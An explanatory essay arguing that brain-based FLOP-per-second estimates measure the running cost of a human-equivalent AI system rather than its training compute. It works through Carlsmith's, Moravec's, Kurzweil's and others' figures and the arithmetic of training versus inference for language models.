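# Brain FLOP per Second as an Estimate of Running Cost, Not of Training Compute

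## What a brain estimate in FLOP per second measures

Since the 1970s, people trying to forecast human-level artificial intelligence have estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. They then work out when a computer that fast will exist or become cheap, and treat that year as a rough date for machines that think as well as people. Even if the estimate is right, the date may not follow from it, because the computer also needs a program that can think as well as a person. With the methods that now dominate the field, engineers would get such a program by training it, and an estimate of the brain's speed doesn't include the computation used in training.

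### Totals and rates

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. A count of FLOP is a total, like a distance, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a rate, like a speed. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) performs about 9 × 10^19 FLOP in a day and 3 × 10^22 in a year, but you can't tell from its speed alone how long a particular job will take. The common abbreviation "FLOPS" is ambiguous, since some writers use it for the plural and others for the rate. These quantities differ so widely that people mostly compare their exponents, where a difference of one means a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

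Most current AI systems are neural networks, and the total FLOP needed to train one is very different from the FLOP per second needed to run it. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that series are called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. During training, a computer runs the network on a huge number of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. Using the trained network is called inference. A language model, for instance, reads and writes text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average, and processing each token takes a certain number of FLOP.

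Inference compute, or running cost, is naturally expressed as a rate, which is the FLOP per token multiplied by the number of tokens per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used in the whole training run, and it stays the same however many questions the finished system answers.

### How Carlsmith reached 10^15

The brain has no specification sheet, so its FLOP per second has to be estimated. The fullest attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (now called Coefficient Giving) that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. His background is in philosophy, and he warns repeatedly that the results are back-of-the-envelope figures in an unsettled science.

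His mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce the brain's performance. The functional method takes the computation used by existing programs that can roughly do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method uses the laws of physics to calculate the most operations the brain could perform on its power use of about 20 watts. The communication method, which he only sketches, bases its estimate on how fast the brain moves information around.

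Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which he sets out in a companion post, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences the next. On the estimates he finds most plausible, a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals arrive at synapses every second. He allows 1 FLOP per signal for a simple model of its effect on the receiving neuron, or up to 100 to leave room for complications, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, and over 10^11 neurons this gives the same range again.

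The brain also signals in other ways, including through slowly diffusing chemicals, non-neuronal cells and local electric fields, which could raise the estimate. Carlsmith's best guess is that they add little, mostly because each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than ordinary firing. Learning could also raise the estimate. He thinks the compute needed to model it plausibly fits inside the same range, but calls it a significant source of uncertainty. The compute counted for learning is also a rate, because it covers the adjustments a working brain makes to its synapses from one second to the next. It doesn't include the decades of adjustment that brought an adult brain to its present state.

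The other methods give broadly similar estimates but do not establish a precise number. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts from an image-recognition network that uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. At ten pictures a second, roughly the human pace, that is 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he guesses how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much better the cortex does it than the network. These guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Estimates based on newer network models of the retina are higher, between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s, though he trusts these less. The energy argument gives an upper limit of about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s for an ideal computer performing standard operations on 20 watts. Carlsmith doubts that the brain requires more than this, but the limit is not certain, because a brain need not work by anything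 resembling standard operations.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. These are degrees of belief, and the two figures differ by a factor of a million. Most earlier estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^17, but their agreement adds limited support because nearly all of them multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate, so they would share any error in that approach. Neuroscientists can't yet settle the question. They have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

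### Enough, given the right software

If the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, then some program exists that could do any cognitive task a person does, as well and as fast as a person, on a computer running at that speed. A system that can do this is a human-equivalent system. The program can exist without anyone having written it, just as a theorem can have a proof that no one has found, and the estimate does not help anyone find the program.

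The figure is also not a minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks are needed to bridge a river by studying an existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer, and the count doesn't show how many fewer. If the existing bridge is made of steel, one can still ask how many bricks would do the same job, but the question of how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no definite answer. For the same reason, Carlsmith declines to name any number of FLOP/s as the brain's unique equivalent.

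One meaning of "equivalent" that Carlsmith considers bears directly on forecasting. It is the number of FLOP/s a system would need if realistic training and engineering had to be able to produce it. That number could well be higher than 10^15, since the programs people manage to find may be less efficient than the best ones possible. Estimating it also raises hard questions about which kinds of training produce which kinds of system. Carlsmith sets this meaning aside and asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough in principle.

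He also assumes that the computer has everything else it needs, especially enough memory and enough bandwidth to move data in and out of it. In practice, memory or bandwidth often limits a computer before its FLOP/s does. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. A real machine rated at 10^15 FLOP/s could therefore do much less than the idealised machine behind the estimate.

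In 2020, the world lacked a human-equivalent program, not the speed to run one. Carlsmith notes that a V100, a graphics chip costing about $10,000, performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and that the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17. Fugaku's speed was thus some 400 times the figure he thought probably sufficient.

Carlsmith writes that "the hardware required to run an AI system isn't enough", because one also needs the hardware to train it and other resources such as data. His example is ResNet-152, a network that sorts photographs into categories. According to figures from Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, the network uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

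On a computer that runs at 10^10 FLOP/s, the finished network classifies one image a second, but training it would have taken about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. Someone who observed only the finished network at work would correctly measure that it uses 10^10 FLOP/s, but however long they studied it, they wouldn't learn that training took 10^19 FLOP. Anyone estimating the brain's speed from its neurons and synapses is in the same position.

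The factor of a billion is specific to ResNet-152 and to counting per image, so it can't be applied to the brain. Training compute depends on how many examples a system needs, which varies enormously between tasks. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned from about 5 million games against itself. Training compute is still related to running compute, because training a network means running it many times, and a bigger network uses more compute on each pass. Open Philanthropy was interested in the brain's FLOP per second because of this relation. While Carlsmith was writing, his colleague Ajeya Cotra was using his figures as one input to an estimate of training compute. Models of this kind multiply the brain's rate by a duration or a data requirement to get a total.

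### Moravec and Kurzweil

Earlier forecasters predicted a date for human-level AI from the brain's speed, without estimating total training compute. The two best known are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer. Neither believed that fast hardware alone would be enough for a machine to think.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his estimate on the retina, because robot-vision programs already did something similar. He described the retina as detecting edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS,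 or 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec supported this estimate with Deep Blue, which had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov the year before with chess-playing power equivalent to 3 million MIPS. That is about a thirtieth of his brain estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This comparison adds little support, because Moravec offers no separate evidence for that fraction.

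He estimated the date by extrapolating the falling price of computation. He reasoned that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which would happen in the 2020s if the trend continued.

Moravec had been making such forecasts for a quarter of a century by then. In the 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that existing computers fell short by a factor of a million, and thought the gap could close in ten years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his brain estimate rose from 10^12 operations per second in the early 1970s to 10^13 in the mid-1980s, when he first used the retina, and to 10^14 in the 1990s, when he scaled up by volume instead of by number of neurons. The last revision barely changed his forecast date, because prices had begun to fall faster. In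 the 1980s he expected a sufficient computer for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected one ten times as powerful for $1,000 by about 2030.

Kurzweil used a simpler calculation. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, expected a personal computer specialised for neural networks to reach that speed in 2012. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, moved the date for a $1,000 machine to around 2023. He was not worried about errors in the brain figure because, when computing power per dollar doubles every year or so, an error of several orders of magnitude shifts the date by relatively few years.

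As hardware forecasts these were uneven. At the V100's price in 2020, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s. That is a tenth of Moravec's figure, with most of his decade still to run, and a two-thousandth of Kurzweil's. (Instructions, "calculations" and FLOP are not quite the same unit, so the comparison is rough.)

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that hardware capacity is "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to scan a brain in fine detail and copy its design to a computer. The scans would first use thin frozen slices and eventually microscopic robots inside the brain. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), his dates were about 2020 for a $1,000 computer with a brain's processing power and 2029 for largely mastering the software.

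If brain copying worked, forecasting a date from the brain's speed would be much less of a mistake. A detailed enough copy of an adult's brain would already have that adult's knowledge and skills, so it would need no training run. Most of the cost would be for scanning the brain and running the copy. But nobody has made such a copy, and today's most capable systems got their abilities from training. Kurzweil knew about that route too, and pointed out in a 1992 column that artificial networks would have to learn, as the human brain does for at least a couple of decades before it is ready for most useful work. In 2001 he described spending years teaching one research computer to recognise speech from thousands of hours of recordings, after which any other computer could download the result in seconds. He used this example to show how easily machines share knowledge, but he did not add the cost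 of the teaching to his forecast.

Moravec came closer to doing so. He expected robots to learn most of what they knew, and he wrote of "decoupling training from use." Big computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of one that fits in a robot, would work through large training sets and copy the results into any number of cheaper machines. By his estimate of the brain, such a factory computer would run at 10^17 instructions a second. But the factor of 1,000 is a guess about relative speed, and he didn't say how long training would take, so it doesn't give a total for training compute. He gave a date of the 2020s for the robot's computer but no date for the factory's.

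In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program had been told about the world. He saw no particular reason for progress on those problems to keep pace with processor speed. Moravec replied that computer power was, at the time, "the pacing factor for AI". He expected engineers to find the necessary software by trial and error. He estimated that evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, and said that engineering had already retraced much of that ground.

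Moravec then offered Hanson a toy model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, and the power of a workstation doubles every year. Full AI arrives in year 20, when a single workstation reaches 100 million MIPS. In the model, the system exists as soon as one machine can run it, and finding the software requires no computing time beyond what the researchers' workstations provide. Moravec saw a problem with this assumption. If all but ten of the researchers were dismissed and each of the ten got a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then.

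Hanson replied that this was only the start of a model. Moravec would still have to state how many trials the job needed, what resources each one took, and how the number of trials varied with the number of researchers. Neither man had figures for any of this in 1998. Machine learning researchers now have at least a unit for part of it, because the computer carries out the trials in a training run, and they can measure the computation those trials use in FLOP. Carlsmith similarly writes that a forecast that included training requirements would begin to quantify how hard the right software is to create.

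## What it would cost to run a human-equivalent system

The brain figure gives a rough idea of how much hardware it would take to run each copy of a finished human-equivalent program. Comparing it with what a language model uses requires a common unit of time, because a computer can run the same model quickly or slowly.

Cotra (2020) uses FLOP per subjective second in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) A subjective second is the amount of a model's processing that corresponds to what a person takes in or does in one second. Running a model at ten subjective seconds per second of clock time takes ten times the FLOP/s of running it at one, and gets ten times as much work done in the same time. For a person, a subjective second lasts one second of clock time, so the brain's FLOP/s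 is also its FLOP per subjective second.

### From parameters to FLOP per second

When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter it uses by a number from the previous stage of the network and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so the running cost is roughly:

FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the same rule to estimate the running cost of current models. Active parameters are the ones the network uses for a given token, and they can be a small part of the total. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and a router picks a few for each token. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. As its name indicates,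 it has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active.

The formula also needs the number of tokens in one subjective second. The convention here is 10, though nothing in a network fixes this number. Cotra expects 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second to be enough for human speed (a forward pass is one run through the network, which for a language model usually means one token). People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4 and type slightly more than 1, which suggests a few tokens a second. Reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds suggest 4 to 10 passes a second, if each pass is one action. Ten is the top of Cotra's range and leaves some room for thought that a person doesn't put into words. At 1 token per second, the running costs below would be a tenth as large.

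At 10 tokens per second, a system that uses 10^15 FLOP/s has about 5 × 10^13 (50 trillion) active parameters. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the brain estimate. Fifty billion is realistic for a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), since *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* treats 100 billion active parameters as an overestimate for such models in early 2026. A model with 100 billion would use 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Companies generally don't publish the sizes of their best commercial models, so outsiders can't do this calculation for them.

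The 50-trillion-parameter system would also strain a computer's memory and bandwidth. At one byte per parameter, it fills 50 terabytes of memory. To serve a single user at 10 tokens per second, the computer would have to read all 50 terabytes ten times a second, while a fast gaming graphics card reads about 1 terabyte a second. Operators avoid much of this memory traffic by processing many users' tokens together, so that each parameter read serves all of them. Running a single copy of a large model is therefore much more expensive than its FLOP count suggests, but the cost per copy is much closer to the FLOP-based estimate when a thousand copies run side by side.

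### The thousandfold gap

The gap between 10^12 and 10^15 FLOP/s doesn't measure how much language models still have to improve. Carlsmith's figure is not a minimum, so a program that needed only a thousandth of it would not contradict him. The gap also doesn't imply that a model a thousand times larger would match a person. A model that falls short at some task might need more parameters, but it might instead need different training, a different architecture or the ability to keep learning while it works, and you can't tell which from its FLOP/s.

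10^12 FLOP/s is enough for any task that a model with 50 billion active parameters already does as well and as fast as a person.

The gap also depends on how much of the brain one counts and how fast the model runs. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that much of the brain runs the body or handles movement and the senses. The cerebellum contains a large fraction of all neurons but seems to matter little for having a mind, and people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. He suggests that the part that matters might need 10^14 FLOP/s or less. He also assumes 100 tokens per second, which is faster than the convention here. With both of his choices, the model with 50 billion active parameters uses 10^13 FLOP/s and the brain uses 10^14, so the gap shrinks to a factor of ten. At 1 token per second and the full brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s,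 it grows to a factor of ten thousand.

### Why estimates run from 10^14 to 10^21

Cotra estimates that running a transformative model would take around 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She needs a figure that Carlsmith set aside, the compute used by a program that people could find by training the kinds of network they know how to build. She expects such a program to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. The factor of ten is a judgement based on how sophisticated neural network architectures seemed in 2020, rather than a measurement, and 10^16 is the centre of a wide probability distribution.

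Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that far less compute would be enough. He gives 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound for running a system that does original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. His estimate assumes that people have known how to build such a system for a few years and have had time to make it efficient. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

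He starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13–10^15 signals arriving at synapses each second and narrows it to 10^13–10^14. He thinks the brain has about 10^14 synapses, and that the higher estimate of 10^15 comes partly from assuming that all neurons have as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also thinks the average neuron fires closer to once every ten seconds than once a second. He then allows 1 FLOP per signal, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second.

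Byrnes thinks the real requirement is lower still, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods would write them directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but it needs vastly more to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same calculation. He would therefore lower the estimate by another factor of perhaps 100, though he says he gives no justification for that number. His bound of 10^14 doesn't depend on this reduction, but it does assume that 1 FLOP per signal is enough, which is much less certain.

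Critics have raised two objections to the estimate, and each leads to a figure near 10^17 FLOP/s. The first is that graphics chips reach their rated speed only when they multiply dense blocks of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a chip running the same circuit would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The second is that each synapse has complicated internal chemistry that matters for learning, which might take 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second to model. Byrnes replies that both objections assume a close copy of the brain's wiring, which a good engineer wouldn't make. That is reasonable, but nobody can test it until someone has written a human-equivalent program.

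He originally estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of information, roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The RTX 4090 can read that much 100 times a second, which he thought was enough for thinking at human speed. He has since corrected the estimate to 100 gigabytes. He also accepted that a brain may need much more capacity than its useful knowledge takes up, because while learning it has to keep track of many tentative guesses, most of them wrong. He says neither change affected his conclusion much, since he had allowed a large margin. But the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, and even if 100 gigabytes fitted, it could read them at most ten times a second. The corrections don't change his estimate of FLOP/s, but they make it harder to believe that a single gaming computer would be enough.

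Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, take nearly the opposite view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.) They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They say an artificial system might need much less, because it has fewer design constraints than a brain, or much more, because early versions are crude and silicon has its own constraints. They give an 80% chance that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, or roughly 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP/s. They also estimate that 2023 hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and they expect it to improve at most 100-fold in 15 years. From these estimates, they find a 16% chance that running a human-equivalent system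 will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043, assuming someone has already worked out how to build one and how to make it learn faster than people do.

These estimates imply very different numbers of chips. According to Shiller, Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip of the current Blackwell generation, has a peak speed of 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts.

| Estimate | FLOP per subjective second | B200 chips per system, at peak speed |
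|---|---|---|
| Byrnes (upper bound) | 10^14 | 0.02 |
| Carlsmith (probably enough) | 10^15 | 0.2 |
| Cotra (central estimate) | 10^16 | 2 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (the brain itself) | 10^20 to 10^21 | 22,000 to 220,000 |

At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a system running at Carlsmith's estimate costs about 4 cents an hour. At 10^20 FLOP/s it costs about $4,400 an hour, excluding the chips. Real programs don't reach peak speed, so the true costs are higher in every row, but this adds little compared with the differences between rows. Running cost is hardly an obstacle if Carlsmith is about right, but it could determine whether a human-equivalent system is practical if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about the brain.

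Today's language models are evidence against the upper part of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range. The bottom of the range, 10^16 FLOP/s, is ten thousand times what a model with 50 billion active parameters uses, and models of about that size already write fluent prose and working code. The remaining tasks may be far more demanding, but they would have to need a hundred million times as much computation as those models use to reach 10^20 FLOP/s.

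### Counting workers and minds

Dividing the available computing power by the amount needed to run one system gives the number of systems that could run at once. Two recent works do this with Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second.

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) models how AI automation might affect economic growth. It counts "digital workers", the number of people who would be needed to do the same work as the AI systems assigned to a task. It calculates this number by dividing the running compute assigned to the task by the running compute required for one worker's output. Harder tasks require more compute per worker. The easiest require 10^15 FLOP per year, which Epoch AI estimates from an early program for reading printed characters. That annual figure equals only about 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s, compared with 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.

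Epoch AI bases its estimate of the compute needed for the hardest tasks on the brain. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Epoch AI raises this to 10^24 a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, because the brain is known to be highly efficient, and allows for an error of a factor of 100 either way. It therefore assumes that an artificial system needs about 30 times as much compute as the brain, where Cotra assumed 10 times. Between the easiest and hardest tasks, *GATE* assumes that the exponent rises linearly. A task halfway up the scale then needs about 10^12 FLOP/s, which is also what a model with 50 billion active parameters uses at 10 tokens a second.

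*GATE* assumes that 10^28 FLOP a year were available for running AI systems at the start of 2025. If a system able to do the hardest tasks had existed then, that hardware could have run about 10,000 digital workers on those tasks. With Carlsmith's figure unadjusted, the count would have been about 330,000. Within Epoch AI's own margin of error, it could be anywhere from 100 to a million. *GATE* treats the compute needed to train such a system as a separate input.

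Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many "digital minds" there might be in the coming decades. By this he means AI systems with traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, which might lead people to give them moral consideration. One of his two methods projects the world's total computing power, assumes that some share of it runs digital minds, and divides that share by the computing power each mind needs. In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP/s at peak in 2030. If 0.01% of that goes to digital minds, it supports about 62,000 of them at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 44 million if each needs only as much as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023.

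The choice of unit changes the answer by a factor of about 700. Shiller thinks AI models are a better guide than brains, since future systems probably won't have a biological design, and his headline forecasts use the Llama-2 figure. His definition allows this because a digital mind need not be able to do everything a person does. But the 44 million are then not human-equivalent systems, and it would be a mistake to treat them as a workforce. For a larger model, Llama-3 405B, he mistakenly gives 8 × 10^14 FLOP for 100 tokens. The rule he cites, two FLOP per parameter per token, gives 8 × 10^13, so using his figure would make the count ten times too low.

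The traffic of a real service shows the same effect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites figures from OpenRouter, a company that routes users' requests to many models and handles about 2 × 10^12 tokens a day. At 10 tokens per subjective second, that equals about 2.3 million models reading and writing around the clock at human pace. Even if each had 100 billion active parameters, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough to run only about 4,600 systems at the brain figure.

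### Cost per second and cost per task

All of these counts are based on the assumption that an artificial system needs about as many subjective seconds as a person to do the same job. That assumption fails for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The length of the chain varies greatly with the question and with how much effort the operator allows. FLOP per token barely change, at least while the chain is short, but the number of tokens can rise a hundredfold.

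The average OpenRouter request in late 2025 had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 tokens of response. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, that takes about 6 × 10^14 FLOP, less than one second's worth of the brain figure. If the same model wrote 60,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered, the request would take about eleven times as many FLOP. At 10 tokens a second, the reasoning alone would take 100 minutes. In practice an operator would run the model faster, which would shorten the user's wait without changing the total FLOP.

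Long chains also make each token more expensive. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the cost of a token as 2 FLOP per active parameter plus a second term for attention, the part of the network that compares each new token with all the earlier ones:

FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × heads × head width × number of earlier tokens

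The heads each make their own comparison in parallel, and the head width is how many numbers each one works with. In a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, 60 layers, and 64 heads of width 128, the second term adds about 2 million FLOP for every earlier token. After 50,000 tokens it is as large as the first term, so each new token takes twice the compute that the simple rule predicts.

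Operators can try to save compute by stopping the reasoning once more of it is unnecessary, but detecting that point also takes compute. In the experiments in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, repeatedly forcing the model to give a provisional answer took between 43% and 83% as much compute as the original reasoning.

At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain figure implies that a job that takes a person an hour requires 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Ignoring the compute used for attention, a model with 50 billion active parameters that finishes the job in 20,000 tokens uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP, about 1,800 times less. If the model needs 100 attempts of 200,000 tokens each, it uses 2 × 10^18 FLOP, more than half of the brain-based estimate. In both cases it uses 10^12 FLOP per subjective second. *GATE* partly accounts for this by letting extra running compute, up to 100,000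 times the normal amount for a task, make up for a smaller training run. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how much compute a system uses per second and still disagree by several orders of magnitude about how much work a data centre full of such systems would do in a day.

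## Why the running cost does not fix the training cost

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token in a text, over an enormous number of small training steps. Training compute is therefore the compute per step multiplied by the number of steps. The compute per step, like the running cost, depends on how many parameters the model uses, but the number of steps does not.

### Six FLOP per parameter per token

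For simplicity, we can count one token as one step, although in practice the computer processes a large batch of tokens before adjusting the parameters. The step begins with a forward pass, which predicts the next token and takes 2 FLOP per parameter, as it does in the finished model.

The computer then works backwards through the network from the error in that guess. At each parameter it calculates how the error would change if that parameter were slightly different, which shows how to adjust it. It also calculates how the error would change if the number arriving from the previous stage were slightly different, which it needs in order to continue the calculation there. Each result takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass costs about 4 FLOP, twice as much as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives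 the same ratio. The adjustment itself adds little, because it happens only once per batch. The total is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters replaces the total. The rule leaves out the extra compute that attention needs for long texts, and it covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments and failed attempts.

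Training a dense model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Running the model at 10 tokens per second takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At that rate, the compute used for training would be enough to run one copy for 6 × 10^12 seconds, or about 190,000 years.

Training the same model on ten times as much data takes 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to run one copy for 1.9 million years. But the model still has 10^12 parameters and needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s to run at 10 tokens per second. It will probably be better at its work, but you couldn't tell the two versions apart by measuring how much computation they use when running.

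Dividing the training cost by the running cost per token makes the number of parameters cancel out:

(6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (2 × parameters) = 3 × training tokens

Whatever a model's size, training it takes as much compute as running it on three times as many tokens as it learned from. The ratio of training compute to running compute, which was a billion for ResNet-152, therefore depends on how much data the developer used. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and running it takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a ratio of 10^12 (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023, *Trading off compute in training and inference*).

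Villalobos and Atkinson also noticed that, among language models published since 2012, the FLOP for one forward pass is usually close to the square root of the training FLOP, though with a lot of variation. For GPT-3, the square root is about 5 × 10^11, which is close to the actual FLOP for one forward pass. If the pattern were dependable, a forecaster could square the FLOP for a forward pass to get the training FLOP. But the pattern arose because developers who built bigger models also tended to use more data, as scaling laws recommend, and they can stop doing that at any time.

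### Training small models for longer

A developer who expects many users can save money by training a smaller model on more data until it performs as well as a larger one would have. Villalobos and Atkinson imagine 300 million people who each send a model one query a day, with 1,000 tokens per query. The model would process about 110 trillion tokens a year. For a model the size of GPT-3, that takes about ten times as much compute as training it on the recommended amount of data.

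Llama-2 7B, the model Shiller used as a unit for counting digital minds, is a simple example. Meta reported that it has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that training takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. At the commonly recommended 20 tokens per parameter, Meta could have used the same compute to train a model with about 26 billion parameters. That model would probably have been somewhat better, but running it would have taken nearly four times as much compute.

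OpenAI's later open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, as reported in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). That is about 16 times GPT-3's training compute, yet gpt-oss-120b needs only about a thirtieth as much compute per token as GPT-3. Squaring its 10^10 FLOP per token would give a training estimate of 10^20 FLOP, nearly 50,000 times too low.

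The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters and an estimated training compute of 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The larger model takes 1.4 times as much compute to run and 9 times as much to train. The training figures are estimates, but they would have to be very wrong for the two ratios to match.

Ruiloba Portilla finds the same trend across a larger set of models. The ratio of a model's size to the size a scaling law would recommend for its training compute has been falling each year to 0.58 of its value the year before, which halves it about every 15 months.

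Developers can't keep shrinking a network and training it on more data, because a small network eventually can't make use of the extra data. From a published scaling law, Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that developers can cut running cost by a factor of about 5 without losing performance if they use about 16 times as much training compute. The smaller model needs a fifth as much compute per token, so 16 times the compute can process 80 times the data. For the trillion-parameter example, that means a model with 200 billion parameters and 1.6 × 10^15 training tokens, assuming that much useful text could be found. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that the smallest workable model is about 30% of the recommended size, but also cites experiments in which much smaller models still did well. The limit probably depends on the task. Rare and complicated skills seem to need a larger network, because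 the common patterns in the data use up a small one's capacity.

### Exchanging one kind of compute for the other

Using more data is only one way to shift compute between training and running a model. Villalobos and Atkinson studied several others and estimated how much compute each could save while keeping performance the same.

Pruning uses more training compute to produce a network that takes less compute to run. The developer trains a network, deletes the parameters closest to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. Repeating this until a tenth of the network remains cuts the compute needed to run it tenfold. If each round removes 20% of the remaining parameters, the whole process takes about 4.5 times as much training compute as a single run of the full network, with each round using less than the one before because the network is smaller.

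Other methods reduce training compute by having the finished system use more compute on each task. In a board game, a program can search through many possible moves and replies before it plays, running the network once for each position it considers. On a programming problem, a system can write many solutions and keep the best.

| Method | Tested on | Training compute | Running compute per task |
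|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | Language | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Pruning | Images | 5 times more | 10 times less |
| Searching ahead | The board game Hex | 10 times less | 40 times more |
| Many attempts, ten submitted | Programming | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Many attempts, all checked | Programming | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |

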